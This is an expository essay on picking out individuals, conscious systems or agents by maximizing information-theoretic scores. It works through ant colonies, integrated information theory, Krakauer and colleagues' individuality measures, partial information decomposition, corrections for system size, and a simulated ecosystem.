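# Choosing the boundary of an agent by maximizing a measure of information or goal-directedness

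## What it means to choose a boundary by maximizing a score

Scientists usually take the boundary between a system and its surroundings as given. A physiologist who studies a frog treats the frog as the system and the pond as its environment, and rarely has to defend the choice. Proponents of a few theories instead calculate the boundary. They compute a score for each way of dividing a collection of parts into a system and everything else, and accept the division with the highest score. The two best-known of these theories use scores from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction.

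### An ant or its colony

Social insects show why such a calculation would be useful. Longhorn crazy ants carry large pieces of food home in teams, while other ants clear gravel from the path ahead. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, replaced the gravel with beads and recorded 292 removals. The ants mostly took beads about 40 millimetres from the food on the side facing the nest, which opened a lane where the load would later pass. A load took a median of 13 seconds to get through an empty corridor and 182 seconds when the ants first had to clear it of beads.

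The individual ants do not seem to be planning, although the behavior looks planned. In one experiment, only 8 of the 18 bead-clearing ants that the researchers followed had touched the food. In 97% of the first removals they checked, another ant had left a fresh scent mark near the bead beforehand. When they put out tuna oil, which provokes heavy marking, ants cleared beads although there was no load to move. Fonio and colleagues conclude that single ants do not represent the goal internally and that the goal-directedness appears at the level of the group. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for ants steering a load through a puzzle. Larger groups did better, helped by a short-term memory that lay in the ordered state of the group.

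So it is unclear whether an ant or a colony clears the path. Biologists have long had reasons to count the colony as an individual. *Revising the Superorganism*, a review of the idea, lists several: a colony acts as a cohesive unit, persists without merging into other colonies, develops, and in some species reproduces as a whole. Most of these also apply to a single ant.

More facts about ants would help only so far, because the answer also depends on what counts as an individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, the historians Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart found twenty-three criteria for individuals or organisms in two hundred years of literature. A lichen, a fungus living with a photosynthesizing partner, can count as one individual, two or three, depending on one's purposes. The philosopher John Dupré accepts that the answer can depend on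 such choices, and writes that whether a group of microbes is an ecological community or an organism "may be a matter of biological judgment".

Others would rather have a rule. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) suspect that judgement relies on familiar features such as cell membranes, which may be ways that particular organisms solved the problem of holding together rather than what makes them individuals. Ideally, they write, visitors to an exoplanet would have a procedure for finding individuals with little prior knowledge of the life there. An earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), compares the project to Alan Turing's definition of computation, which gave a single formal procedure in place of a contentious library of definitions. Two people who apply the same rule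 to the same data get the same answer, even when it surprises them, though choosing and defending the score still takes judgement.

### The four parts of a maximizing rule

Any rule that chooses a boundary by maximizing a score starts from a list of *units*, the variables that can make up a system, such as ants, neurons or the concentrations of chemicals in a pond. A *candidate* is a set of units considered as a possible system, and the remaining units are its environment. The *boundary* separates the two. Three units A, B and C yield seven candidates: each unit alone, the three pairs, and all three together. In general, *n* units yield 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, so each added unit roughly doubles the number of candidates.

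The *score* is a number computed for each candidate from how the units behave. The *winner* is the candidate with the highest score among those it competes with. The score contains most of a theory's scientific content, because it expresses what the theorist thinks a conscious system, an organism or an agent is.

A rule also needs a policy for candidates that share units. Suppose there are four units, and {A, B} scores 3, {C, D} scores 2, all four together score 1.5, and every other candidate scores 0. A theorist who wants one winner overall keeps {A, B}. A theorist who makes candidates compete only when they have a unit in common keeps both pairs, since the pairs share no units and each scores higher than all four together. A theorist who accepts every candidate scoring above 1 keeps all three, which gives two small systems inside a large one. If overlapping candidates must compete and only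 the highest scorer is kept, an ant and its colony can never both be systems.

The last part is the search for the highest-scoring set. Four units form only fifteen candidate sets, so one can score them all. A brain has too many sets of neurons for that, and a shortcut may miss the best one. One shortcut is to start with a single unit, keep adding whichever unit raises the score most, and stop when no addition raises it. In the example, a search that starts with A stops at {A, B} and never examines {C, D}.

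### Two rules, and what their authors wanted from them

Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators have revised repeatedly. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out its fourth version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with properties that they take every experience to have, such as being unified and being definite, and translate these into requirements on the physical system that underlies the experience. They score each candidate system by its system integrated information (φ_s), which is roughly how much of its causal power over itself it loses under the cut that damages it least. Under their exclusion postulate, only the highest-scoring of several overlapping candidates exists as a conscious system.

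David Krakauer and Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute developed the information theory of individuality, a biological theory, with Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich and Nihat Ay. They presented it in a 2014 preprint and a 2020 article. They treat individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. One of their scores, organismal individuality (A*), is the amount of information that a candidate's present state gives about its next state. Unlike Tononi's group, they want to allow individuals inside individuals, such as organelles in cells and cells in bodies.

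Neither group designed its rule to find agents, meaning things that act in pursuit of goals. A system could in principle be conscious without doing anything, and Krakauer and colleagues expect one of their measures to pick up vortices in a fluid, which persist without having goals. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, identifying an agent "becomes a formal optimization problem", and too coarse a boundary reduces the goal-directed work that the system can perform. A more direct option is to use goal-directedness as the score. For instance, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

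### States, bits and interventions

Both information-based rules apply to systems that move from state to state with given probabilities. Consider an ant that is either carrying or idle, and suppose that from one minute to the next it stays as it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. These numbers are its *transition probabilities*. For several units one writes them in a table with a row for each present state of the whole collection and a column for each next state, so three two-state ants need eight rows and eight columns. Usually an ant's next state depends on the other ants as well as on its own state. Albantakis and colleagues assume that, once the present state of everything is fixed, the units update independently of one another. The probability of a joint next state is then the product of the probabilities for the single units:

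p(next state | present state) = p(next state of unit 1 | present state) × … × p(next state of unit n | present state)

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

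I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. In the long run the ant above carries half the time, so if we don't know its current state, its state in the next minute has 1 bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin flip. If we do know its current state, 0.47 bits remain. The mutual information between its present and next states is therefore about 0.53 bits.

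*Conditional mutual information* is what one variable reveals about another when a third is already known:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

A second thermometer in a room gives information about the temperature, but nothing more once one has read the first, if both are accurate. The reverse also happens. Let a lamp light when exactly one of two switches is up, and let two people set the switches by separate coin tosses. One switch alone reveals nothing about the lamp. Once the other switch is known, it reveals everything, 1 full bit. The two quantities are linked by the *chain rule*, under which the information that two variables jointly give about a third equals what the first gives plus what the second adds:

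I(X, Z; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X)

For the lamp, that is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. A theorist can use the chain rule to measure how much the environment adds to what a candidate's own state already predicts.

All of these quantities measure prediction, not causation. Two ants may leave the nest at the same moment because the morning has warmed up, so that each predicts the other while neither affects the other. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, note that a common input can produce positive mutual information. Finding causes requires intervening, which means setting a variable and seeing what follows. O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, did this with thirty colonies of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* that had a better nest within reach.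 They removed scouts from outside the nest in ten colonies, removed the same proportion of workers from inside it in ten others, and left ten alone. Compared with the untouched colonies, those that lost scouts moved nests more slowly and those that lost workers from inside moved faster. If the researchers had only watched, they could not have ruled out that another factor, such as cold, both kept scouts at home and slowed the move.

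The probability of y when one observes x is written p(y | x), and its probability when one sets x by intervention is written p(y | do(x)). Albantakis and colleagues use interventional probabilities throughout, setting the system to every possible state in turn. Krakauer and colleagues compute their scores from the process as it runs. The difference can be large even for one unit, such as a memory cell that keeps whatever value it holds and has been 0 whenever it was observed. Its observed entropy is 0, so the mutual information between its successive states is also 0. If an experimenter sets the cell to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, the mutual information is 1 bit. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) proves a related result for cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule. Under the paper's definition of an individual, two systems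 can pass through exactly the same states and still contain different individuals, because they would respond differently to a disturbance.

A *monotone score* never falls when one adds units to a candidate. The total weight of the ants in a candidate is monotone, but their average weight is not. If a score is monotone, no candidate can score higher than the set of all units, so maximization alone cannot place a boundary inside that set. Krakauer and colleagues point out that organismal individuality is monotone. Doubrovinski notes the same problem in a theory that uses different mathematics, where without some constraint the whole configuration would trivially be one individual.

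### What has to be settled before anything is maximized

The ranking of candidates depends on earlier decisions, the most basic of which is the choice of units. If a researcher studying the crazy ants lists only the ants, no score can place the scent marks on the ground inside the winning system, even though those marks prompt the ants to start clearing. If the units are whole ants, no candidate can be smaller than an ant. LuValle and colleagues acknowledge that in their own work the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon are "parts of the experimental specification" and not results.

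The time step matters as much. The ant with a 0.9 chance of staying as it is scores 0.53 bits if we read its state every minute. The same ant scores less than 0.01 bits if we read it every ten minutes, because its state then depends very little on its state ten minutes earlier. If we read it every six seconds, it scores about 0.91 bits. Krakauer and colleagues called the choice of time scale "instrumentally critical" in 2014, and they hope that running the procedure will show which variables and time scales deserve support.

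Albantakis and colleagues go further and also choose the grain, or level of detail, by maximization. In their theory, units, updates and states must have a definite grain, and the grain that exists is again the one that scores highest. This removes some arbitrariness, but it still requires a finest description to start from, ideally of the smallest units that one can observe and manipulate. They concede that in practice a causal model will be neither complete nor that fine. The maximization can then choose only among grains built from the starting description, so it cannot select anything that description omits.

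## Scoring a boundary by how well a system predicts its own future

Krakauer and colleagues base their scores on persistence. A hare that is pregnant today will very probably be pregnant tomorrow, so its present state is a good guide to its next one. A litre of air above a field is a poor candidate for an individual, because the wind will have replaced it by tomorrow. *The information theory of individuality* measures this predictability in bits.

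A candidate's environment also helps to predict its next state, but often provides some of the same information as the candidate's current state. A hare's weight next week depends on its weight now and on the grass, but its weight now already reflects the grass. The theory has several scores because this overlap can be handled in several ways.

### Dividing the credit between a candidate and its environment

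Let S be the present state of a candidate, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the candidate's next state. The chain rule splits the information that S and E jointly carry about S′ in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The total is the same on both lines. On the upper line the candidate gets credit for everything that its own state predicts, and the environment gets only what it adds. On the lower line the environment takes its share before the candidate does. Krakauer and colleagues turn three of these terms into measures:

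- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), is what the candidate's own state predicts about its next state.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is what the candidate's state still adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the candidate.

In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, Krakauer says the organismal measure would pick out humans, other mammals and birds. Ant colonies and spiderwebs, which depend partly on scaffolding in their surroundings, might belong to the colonial form.

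When nC is zero, the candidate is *informationally closed*, meaning that knowing the environment as well as the candidate's state doesn't improve predictions of its next state. A closed candidate can still depend completely on its environment. Suppose the air in some place alternates between warm and cold at every reading. A clock there switches between "day" and "night" by its own mechanism, and a slow thermometer shows what the air was like at the previous reading. Both objects alternate perfectly, so A* is 1 bit for each. The air predicts each object's next state as well as the object's own state does, so neither adds anything once the other is known, and A and nC are both 0. The clock and the thermometer therefore get the same scores, even though the clock runs by itself and the air drives the thermometer.

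Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, describe the clock as modelling and the thermometer as passively adapting. They expect the tie to break in most realistic cases because sensors are noisy. They argue that a system can do better by modelling than by copying when the environment is more predictable than the observations of it. Still, the scores alone do not distinguish modelling from passive adaptation. The 2020 article by Krakauer and colleagues describes a candidate with minimal nC as "completely insensitive to the environment", but the thermometer is a counterexample. Elsewhere, the article correctly notes that closure does not require causal independence.

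### The earlier measure of autonomy

Bertschinger, Olbrich and Ay had met this problem before, in work with Jürgen Jost. They published a measure of a system's autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008), after an earlier version had appeared as a Santa Fe Institute working paper. Their measure is the mutual information between a system's successive states, conditioned on the history of the environment. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it for a history of m steps as

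A_m = H(S′ | E, …) − H(S′ | S, E, …)

where the dots stand for the m − 1 environment states before E. Colonial individuality is the special case m = 1, in which only the latest environment state counts.

The value of A can depend on how much of the environment's history the observer knows. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin every minute and a notebook always holds the last two results. The notebook's next state will contain the present toss and the one before it. An observer who knows only the present toss can learn the earlier one from the notebook, so A is 1 bit. An observer who knows both tosses learns nothing more about the next state from the notebook, so A₂ is 0. Albantakis asks of autonomy measures generally whether stored facts about the environment belong to the system or to the environment.

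The 2008 paper also states when each line of the chain rule is appropriate. Conditioning on the environment works well if the system cannot influence the environment and the two do not act in combination. If the system fully controls its environment, the appropriate measure is I(S′; S), or A*, which ignores the environment. Conditioning would remove some of the system's own contribution, as with a beaver that partly controls the water level of its pond. Subtracting everything the water level predicts would also subtract part of what the beaver did. When influence runs both ways, observation alone does not determine how much of the prediction to attribute to the system.

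Bertschinger and colleagues therefore defined a causal version for cases where we know how the parts interact. The causal version of A* is found by setting the system's state at random, with each state as frequent as it normally is, and measuring how much that state determines the next one. This gives 1 bit for a clock, which stays in the wrong phase if pushed there, and 0 bits for a thermometer, whose next reading is right even if it was pushed to a wrong one. The information theory of individuality keeps the observational formulas but uses them differently. In 2008, A and A* were versions of one quantity, each suited to particular conditions, and by 2020 they marked two kinds of individual.

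### Shared, unique and complementary information

Krakauer and colleagues describe more exactly what each measure contains by using partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). The decomposition divides the information that S and E carry about S′ into four pieces: what is available only from S, only from E, from either one, and only from the two together.

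| Piece | From S alone | From E alone | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | yes | yes |
| Unique to S | yes | no | yes |
| Unique to E | no | yes | yes |
| Complementary | no | no | yes |

Each measure is then a sum of two pieces:

A* = shared + unique to S

A = complementary + unique to S

nC = complementary + unique to E

A lamp with a push button is an example in which only the complementary piece is present. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Its next state is therefore the *exclusive-or* of two facts: the lamp will be on if it is on now or someone presses the button now, but not both. Suppose someone presses the button in half of all minutes, at random. As with the lamp and its two switches, neither fact alone helps predict the next state, and the two together give 1 bit about it. A* is therefore 0, while A and nC both equal 1.

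If the person presses in only one minute out of ten, A* rises to 0.53 bits, nC falls to 0.47 and A stays at 1, although nothing inside the lamp has changed. Albantakis makes the general point that such values depend on the environments in which one observes a system, so they are not intrinsic to the system.

The unique piece appears in both A* and A, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

A* − A = I(S′; E) − nC = shared − complementary

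This difference is the *non-trivial informational closure* of the candidate. Closure is trivial when the environment has nothing to do with the candidate's future, as with a sealed clock in a random world. It is non-trivial when the environment would help predict that future, but the candidate's own state already contains the same information. The clock that runs in step with the weather scores +1, and the randomly switched lamp scores −1. In the 2020 article, a high value means that nature dominates nurture, since the candidate already contains the relevant information about its surroundings.

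Krakauer and colleagues used the same formula in their 2014 preprint but interpreted it the opposite way. They wrote that A* − A should be high when individual and environment "enter into complex synergistic relationships", and suggested a high value as the mark of a colony. But exclusive-or, their own example of synergy, gives the lowest possible value for a two-state system, so the later interpretation is the one that fits the algebra. In the preprint they also expected single organisms to have a high A, which became the mark of colonies in 2020.

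Researchers have not agreed on how to compute the four pieces. Ordinary information theory gives only three numbers, I(S′; S), I(S′; E) and the joint information, to determine four unknowns. *Shared Information* (2012) points out that defining any one kind of piece, shared, unique or complementary, would determine the rest. Researchers have proposed many such definitions. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reports criticism that Williams and Beer's own definitions overestimate the shared and complementary pieces and underestimate the unique ones.

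More sources make matters worse. With three of them, for instance a candidate and two separate neighbors, there are eighteen pieces and only seven equations. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that one well-motivated split for two sources has no extension to more sources in which every piece stays at or above zero. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved a broader impossibility. They considered three properties of ordinary information:

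- No piece is negative.
- Relabelling the states changes nothing.
- The chain rule holds for each piece when the thing being predicted has two parts.

No decomposition can have all three properties, even if we weaken the requirement that pieces be non-negative and apply the relabelling requirement only to swapping the two parts. Every definition therefore lacks a property that ordinary mutual information has.

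The dispute does not change the values of A*, A, nC and A* − A, because we can calculate them directly from the probabilities. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use the pieces only to support intuition. But the dispute does affect claims about what a high score consists of, including one they make about their own model.

### The two-unit model

The 2020 article tests the measures on the smallest possible case, one unit as the candidate and one as its environment, each in state +1 or −1. Leaving out a bias term, the candidate's next state is +1 with probability

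p(s′ = +1 | s, e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(α·s + β·e + γ·s·e)))

The coupling α ties the candidate's next state to its own present state, and β ties it to the environment's present state. The coupling γ ties it to the product of those two present states, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so γ on its own produces a noisy exclusive-or. When all three couplings are zero, the candidate's next state is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

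The environment follows a rule of the same form with its own couplings. In the random version these are all zero, so its state is a fresh coin toss at every step. In the correlated version its coupling to its own state is 2, so it keeps the same state from one step to the next with a probability of about 0.98.

Krakauer and colleagues plot the measures over ranges of α and β for different values of γ. Their equations give these values, in bits, for a few settings, with every coupling not listed at zero:

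| Environment | Candidate's couplings | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | α = 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Random | α = 2, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Random | α = 2, β = 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Random | β = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Random | γ = 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Correlated | β = 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 |

The paper reports that when γ is zero, both forms of individuality are easiest to find at high α and β, where it describes them as indistinguishable. The table supports this when α is clearly larger than β, but less so when the two are equal.

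As γ grows, colonial individuality becomes strongest at low α and β, where prediction depends on the interaction, and organismal individuality remains only at high α. Environmental determination becomes almost impossible to tell from colonial individuality, as in the row with γ = 2. The pattern of total information about the next state also reverses, with the minimum at low α and β when γ is 0 and the maximum there when γ is 5.

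In the paper's interpretation, the scores represent unique information in the candidate's state when α and β are high and γ is zero. That depends on the disputed split between unique and shared information. In the row where both couplings are 2, the candidate's own state and the environment's state each carry 0.19 bits about the next state, and together they carry 0.50 bits. The two amounts of 0.19 can be counted as entirely unique, which leaves 0.12 bits of complementary information, or equally as a single shared amount, which leaves 0.31 bits.

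*Computing the Unique Information* uses a definition by Bertschinger and others in which unique and shared information depend only on how each source, taken alone, relates to the target. Here both sources have the same relationship to the target, so neither has any unique information under that definition. Three of the people who developed the information theory of individuality also helped devise the definition.

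In the last row, the environment is correlated over time and the candidate does not depend directly on its own past. Like the thermometer, it copies its environment with a little noise, and it predicts its own future only because the environment changes slowly. Krakauer and colleagues say that the candidate has adapted and that the information flow from the environment is now internalized. But by the conditions stated in 2008, the appropriate measure is A, because the environment in this model never responds to the candidate, and A is 0. A* is useful for forecasting but misleading as evidence that the candidate holds itself together. A* was recommended in 2008 for a system that controls its environment, and the published plots do not cover that case, because the candidate has no influence on the environment in either version.

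### Moving the boundary

The model shows how the scores behave once someone has drawn a boundary. One suggested way to find a boundary is to start with a few variables, add more, and watch the scores. Under this proposal, if A* rises and nC falls, there is reason to think that the larger candidate captures more of the individual. If the addition brings no gain, the new variable was not needed. Absorbing a unit lowers nC by the information that the unit used to supply from outside, but raises it by whatever the remaining environment adds about the unit's own next state, so nC can rise or fall overall.

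The procedure gives an odd result for the copying candidate, the thermometer, in the correlated environment. Adding the air raises A* from 0.70 to 0.96 bits and lowers nC from 0.17 to 0, so the boundary should include the air as well as the thermometer. The air alone already scores 0.87, more than the thermometer does. Part of the problem is that A* and A are monotone, which the paper acknowledges makes them insufficient for finding precise boundaries. Its stated aim is to offer several informational "windows" on individuality, not to find the best partition, and it leaves an optimal algorithm to future work.

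They also leave open the choice of variables and of the time step. Their formulas need a consistent series of measurements over time, such as the firing rates of neurons or the numbers of each cell type, and they assume that someone can measure accurately at any level of detail. Krakauer treated this dependence as a principle, saying in a statement from the Santa Fe Institute that "what we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing."

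Fixed variables are awkward for anything that replaces its parts. In a comparison he calls provisional, Doubrovinski notes that the theory compares the same variables from one step to the next, and concludes that it does not handle complete turnover, division or merging. An ant colony, for example, outlives most of its workers, so no fixed set of individual ants follows it through the years. Variables such as "number of foragers" would, but then the answer depends on having chosen variables that already describe the colony.

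Krakauer and colleagues also concede that prediction alone does not separate living things from other persistent patterns. To make that distinction, they would require robustness, meaning a mechanism that monitors the individual's internal state and corrects deviations, but none of their measures tests for it.

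## Why larger systems score higher, and how size is corrected for

Once the variables and time step are fixed, ranking every candidate by organismal individuality, A*, always puts the set of all units first, sometimes tied with smaller sets. A hare together with a distant church clock scores higher than the hare alone, because the clock's current state predicts its next state, which adds to the total. To pick out the hare, a biologist has to correct for size, and different corrections give different answers.

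### Why adding a unit never lowers the score

As before, let S be a candidate's present state and S′ its next state. Someone now moves one unit from the environment into the candidate. Call the unit's present state D and its next state D′. The enlarged candidate's score is the information that S and D together give about S′ and D′ together. By applying the chain rule twice, Krakauer and colleagues break it into three terms:

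I(S′, D′; S, D) = I(S′; S) + I(D′; S | S′) + I(S′, D′; D | S)

I(S′; S) is the A* of the original candidate. The other two terms are what the enlargement brings:

- I(D′; S | S′) is what the old candidate's present state reveals about the new unit's next state, for someone who already knows the old candidate's next state.
- I(S′, D′; D | S) is what the new unit's present state adds to the prediction of everything in the enlarged candidate, for someone who already knows the old candidate's present state.

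Conditional mutual information cannot be negative, because learning one more fact never raises uncertainty on average. Adding a unit therefore never lowers A*, so no set scores higher than the set of all units.

Most things in a real environment have some memory, so adding them to the candidate raises the score even if they have no connection with it. When two objects are statistically independent, as the hare and the clock roughly are, the A* of the pair is the sum of their separate scores. A stone that never changes adds nothing, because it has no uncertainty to remove. A coin that someone tosses afresh every minute also adds nothing, because it has no memory of its last toss, as long as the tosses affect nothing else.

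Colonial individuality, A, grows in the same way. If R is the state of the environment that remains after the move, A increases by I(S′; D | R) + I(D′; S, D | R, S′), and neither term can be negative. When the system includes all the units, there is no environment left to condition on, so A equals A*.

Environmental determination, nC, does not correct for size. An individual should have a low nC, meaning that its surroundings help little in predicting its future. The set of all units has no surroundings, so its nC is zero, the lowest possible value, and it also has the highest A*.

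### Growing a candidate until prediction stops improving

In a 2014 preprint that already contains the growth result, Krakauer and colleagues proposed a rule for when to stop adding variables. They accept the largest set whose prediction of its own future does not improve when more variables are added. For example, if the set starts as an animal's motor system, adding the animal's metabolism and behavior would greatly improve the prediction, but adding a second animal's limbs, or the metabolism of the species the first animal eats, probably would not.

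This is plausible only if the prediction target stays the same. A second animal's limbs help little in predicting what the first animal will do next. But A* also counts how well the newly added limbs predict themselves, so the score goes up and the expansion continues. If the target remained the original animal, the gain from an added unit would be I(S′; D | S), which is zero for the second animal's limbs. The expansion would then stop, but only after taking in everything outside the animal that helps to predict its next state, such as grass, for a hare.

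In 2020, Krakauer and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from the same algebra. They wrote that obtaining precise boundaries would require a cost function, or "regularizer", that penalizes larger systems. They did not specify one, and came closest when they remarked that individuals maximize their prediction of the future "while minimizing their coding capacity".

### Four units and three corrections

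A small example shows how much depends on the cost. There are four units, each in state 0 or 1:

- a and b swap values at every step.
- c keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes it.
- d is a fresh coin toss at every step.

Separate coin tosses set the starting values of a and b. This matters because swapping never creates new values, so a pair that started at 0 and 0 would stay there and score zero.

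The unit a on its own has an A* of 0, because its next value is b's present value, which is unrelated to its own. Together a and b predict both of their next values exactly, which gives 2 bits. The unit c scores 0.531 bits, like the ant that was either carrying or idle, and d scores 0. The groups {a, b}, {c} and {d} have nothing to do with one another, so their scores add up. There are three common-sense ways to correct the totals for size:

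- *Division*: divide A* by the number of units.
- *Penalty*: subtract a fixed price for every unit.
- *Cut*: split the candidate in two, add up the scores of the two parts on their own, and subtract that sum from the score of the whole. Do this for every possible split and keep the smallest loss.

| Candidate | A* | Divided by size | Price 0.3 per unit | Price 0.7 per unit | Loss under least damaging cut |
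|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 | no cut possible |
| {c} | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.231 | −0.169 | no cut possible |
| {a, b} | 2 | **1.0** | 1.4 | **0.6** | **2** |
| {a, b, c} | **2.531** | 0.844 | **1.631** | 0.431 | 0 |
| {a, b, d} | 2 | 0.667 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| {a, b, c, d} | **2.531** | 0.633 | 1.331 | −0.269 | 0 |

None of the nine other candidates wins under any of these scores.

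When the total is divided by the number of units, adding a unit raises the score only if that unit adds more than the current average. Here c adds 0.531 bits to a pair that averages 1 bit per unit, so it lowers the average. Division therefore favors small cores of highly predictable units. It could exclude a real part of an organism, firmly connected to the rest, because that part adds less than the average.

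With a penalty per unit, the highest-scoring set depends on the size of the penalty. Below 0.531 bits per unit it is {a, b, c}, and between 0.531 and 1 bit it is {a, b}. Above 1 bit every candidate scores below zero, which could be read as a finding that there are no individuals. At a low penalty, the set includes c although c has no connection with a or b. Penalties add up, and so do the scores of independent things, so anything whose own score exceeds its own penalty joins the set. A low enough penalty would therefore count two hares on different continents as one individual.

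The cut is the only one of the three that depends directly on how the units are connected. Separating a from b destroys all 2 bits, while separating c from the pair destroys nothing, so {a, b, c} scores 0. A single unit has no parts to separate, so its score needs a convention. Even if c counted as losing all of its 0.531 bits, {a, b} would still score highest. The system integrated information (φ_s) of integrated information theory is a more elaborate score of this type, calculated from interventions instead of from A*.

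Now suppose that c has a perfect memory and, like a and b, starts from a coin toss. It then scores 1 bit, and {a, b, c} scores 3. Under division, {c}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} all tie at 1 bit per unit. With a penalty per unit, {a, b, c} wins if the penalty is below 1 bit, all three tie at exactly 1 bit, and no penalty makes {a, b} the sole winner. Only the cut still selects {a, b}. Division produces ties in other systems too. Two separate swapping pairs score 4 bits across four units, the same average as either pair alone, so without a further rule division cannot distinguish a single agent from two identical, unrelated agents grouped together.

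Growing a candidate one unit at a time can miss the best set here too. A search that starts from c stops at {c}, because no single addition raises A*, while a search that starts from a reaches {a, b, c}.

So the correction for size determines whether unrelated things can count as one individual and how much a part must contribute to belong to it. Neither of these follows from the idea of persistence that motivated A*.

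### Where the price of size might come from

A penalty of 0.3 bits per unit is arbitrary unless something in the world determines it. The effort of making predictions might do so. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (Bourrat 2023) contrasts the theory of Krakauer and colleagues, in which only the accuracy of a prediction counts, with an approach by Libby and colleagues that also counts the effort of computing and measuring. In their example, two species of fungi and two of algae can combine into lichens. A scientist with limited computing power can predict the population effectively, though less accurately, by tracking it at a coarser level.

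Bourrat argues that an account of individuality should consider the computation a model requires. For example, with 100 operations available and one operation per entity per step, a simulation of ten separate entities runs for 10 steps. If the modeler lumps them into two collectives, it runs for 50. Lumping is worthwhile if the errors it causes are small enough, and Bourrat holds that the acceptable size of error depends on the context.

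This explains where the penalty comes from, but it differs from a penalty per unit. Bourrat's penalty depends on the number of variables in the modeler's description. An elephant described by its position and weight is easy to track, however many cells it has, while a penalty per cell would count heavily against it. Bourrat's penalty also varies with the modeler's equipment. Bourrat accepts this and calls the account "resolutely pragmatic", but it will disappoint anyone who hoped a formula could identify individuals without reference to an observer.

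The growth problem takes a different form in Doubrovinski's theory, which solves it without a penalty for size. The theory follows an object through a cellular automaton by finding the later regions of the grid that carry the effects of disturbing it. A region qualifies if one can work out the disturbance from its contents to within a few bits. If a small region qualifies, so does any larger region around it that is easy to describe, such as an enormous ball of cells. Doubrovinski therefore accepts only connected regions whose size is close to that of the smallest connected region that qualifies. He uses size only to choose among regions that already carry enough information.

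A similar rule for the four units would select the smallest candidate whose A* meets a required minimum. It would select {c} if the minimum is 0.5 bits, {a, b} if it is 2 bits, and {a, b, c} if it is 2.5 bits. The choice of minimum therefore affects the result as much as the size penalty did. It is less arbitrary in Doubrovinski's theory, because the disturbed object determines how much information the later region has to carry. But one must still set two tolerances, one for how many bits may go missing and one for how far a region may exceed the minimum size.

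Division, the penalty and Doubrovinski's rule all use the number of units, so their results depend on how the system is split into units. If a researcher records a and b as one unit with four states, the score per unit doubles from 1 bit to 2, though the system hasn't changed. Doubrovinski notes that a version of his theory unaffected by such regrouping would have to measure size by information instead of by cells, and that he has not checked whether one of his main theorems would still hold.

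### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied A* to simulated evolution and corrected for size by division. They used the Tangled Nature model, which represents each species as a string of ten binary digits, giving 1,024 possible species. At each step the program picks an organism at random and kills it with probability 0.2. It also picks an organism to reproduce with a probability that depends on its fitness. Fitness depends on which other species are present and in what numbers, through randomly drawn interaction strengths between −1 and 1, and it falls as the total population grows. Each digit of the offspring's string flips with a fixed probability, the mutation rate, so a mutant belongs to a different species from its parent.

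At low mutation rates, a small set of species coexists for long periods, until a disruptive mutant appears and a new set eventually takes over. The ecosystem spends more time reorganizing as the mutation rate rises. At 0.042, it spends about as long reorganizing as it does in stable periods, and at 0.05 and above no stable populations form.

Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each mutation rate, each lasting 100,000 generations. Since the ecosystem keeps changing, they estimated probabilities across the 10,000 runs at each point in time, and not along a single run. The state of a group is the list of its species' population sizes. For a group of K species, the score is

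I(S′; S) / K

They calculated it for group sizes from 1 to 15 and averaged over many groups of each size. The results, by mutation rate, were:

| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest average score |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 |

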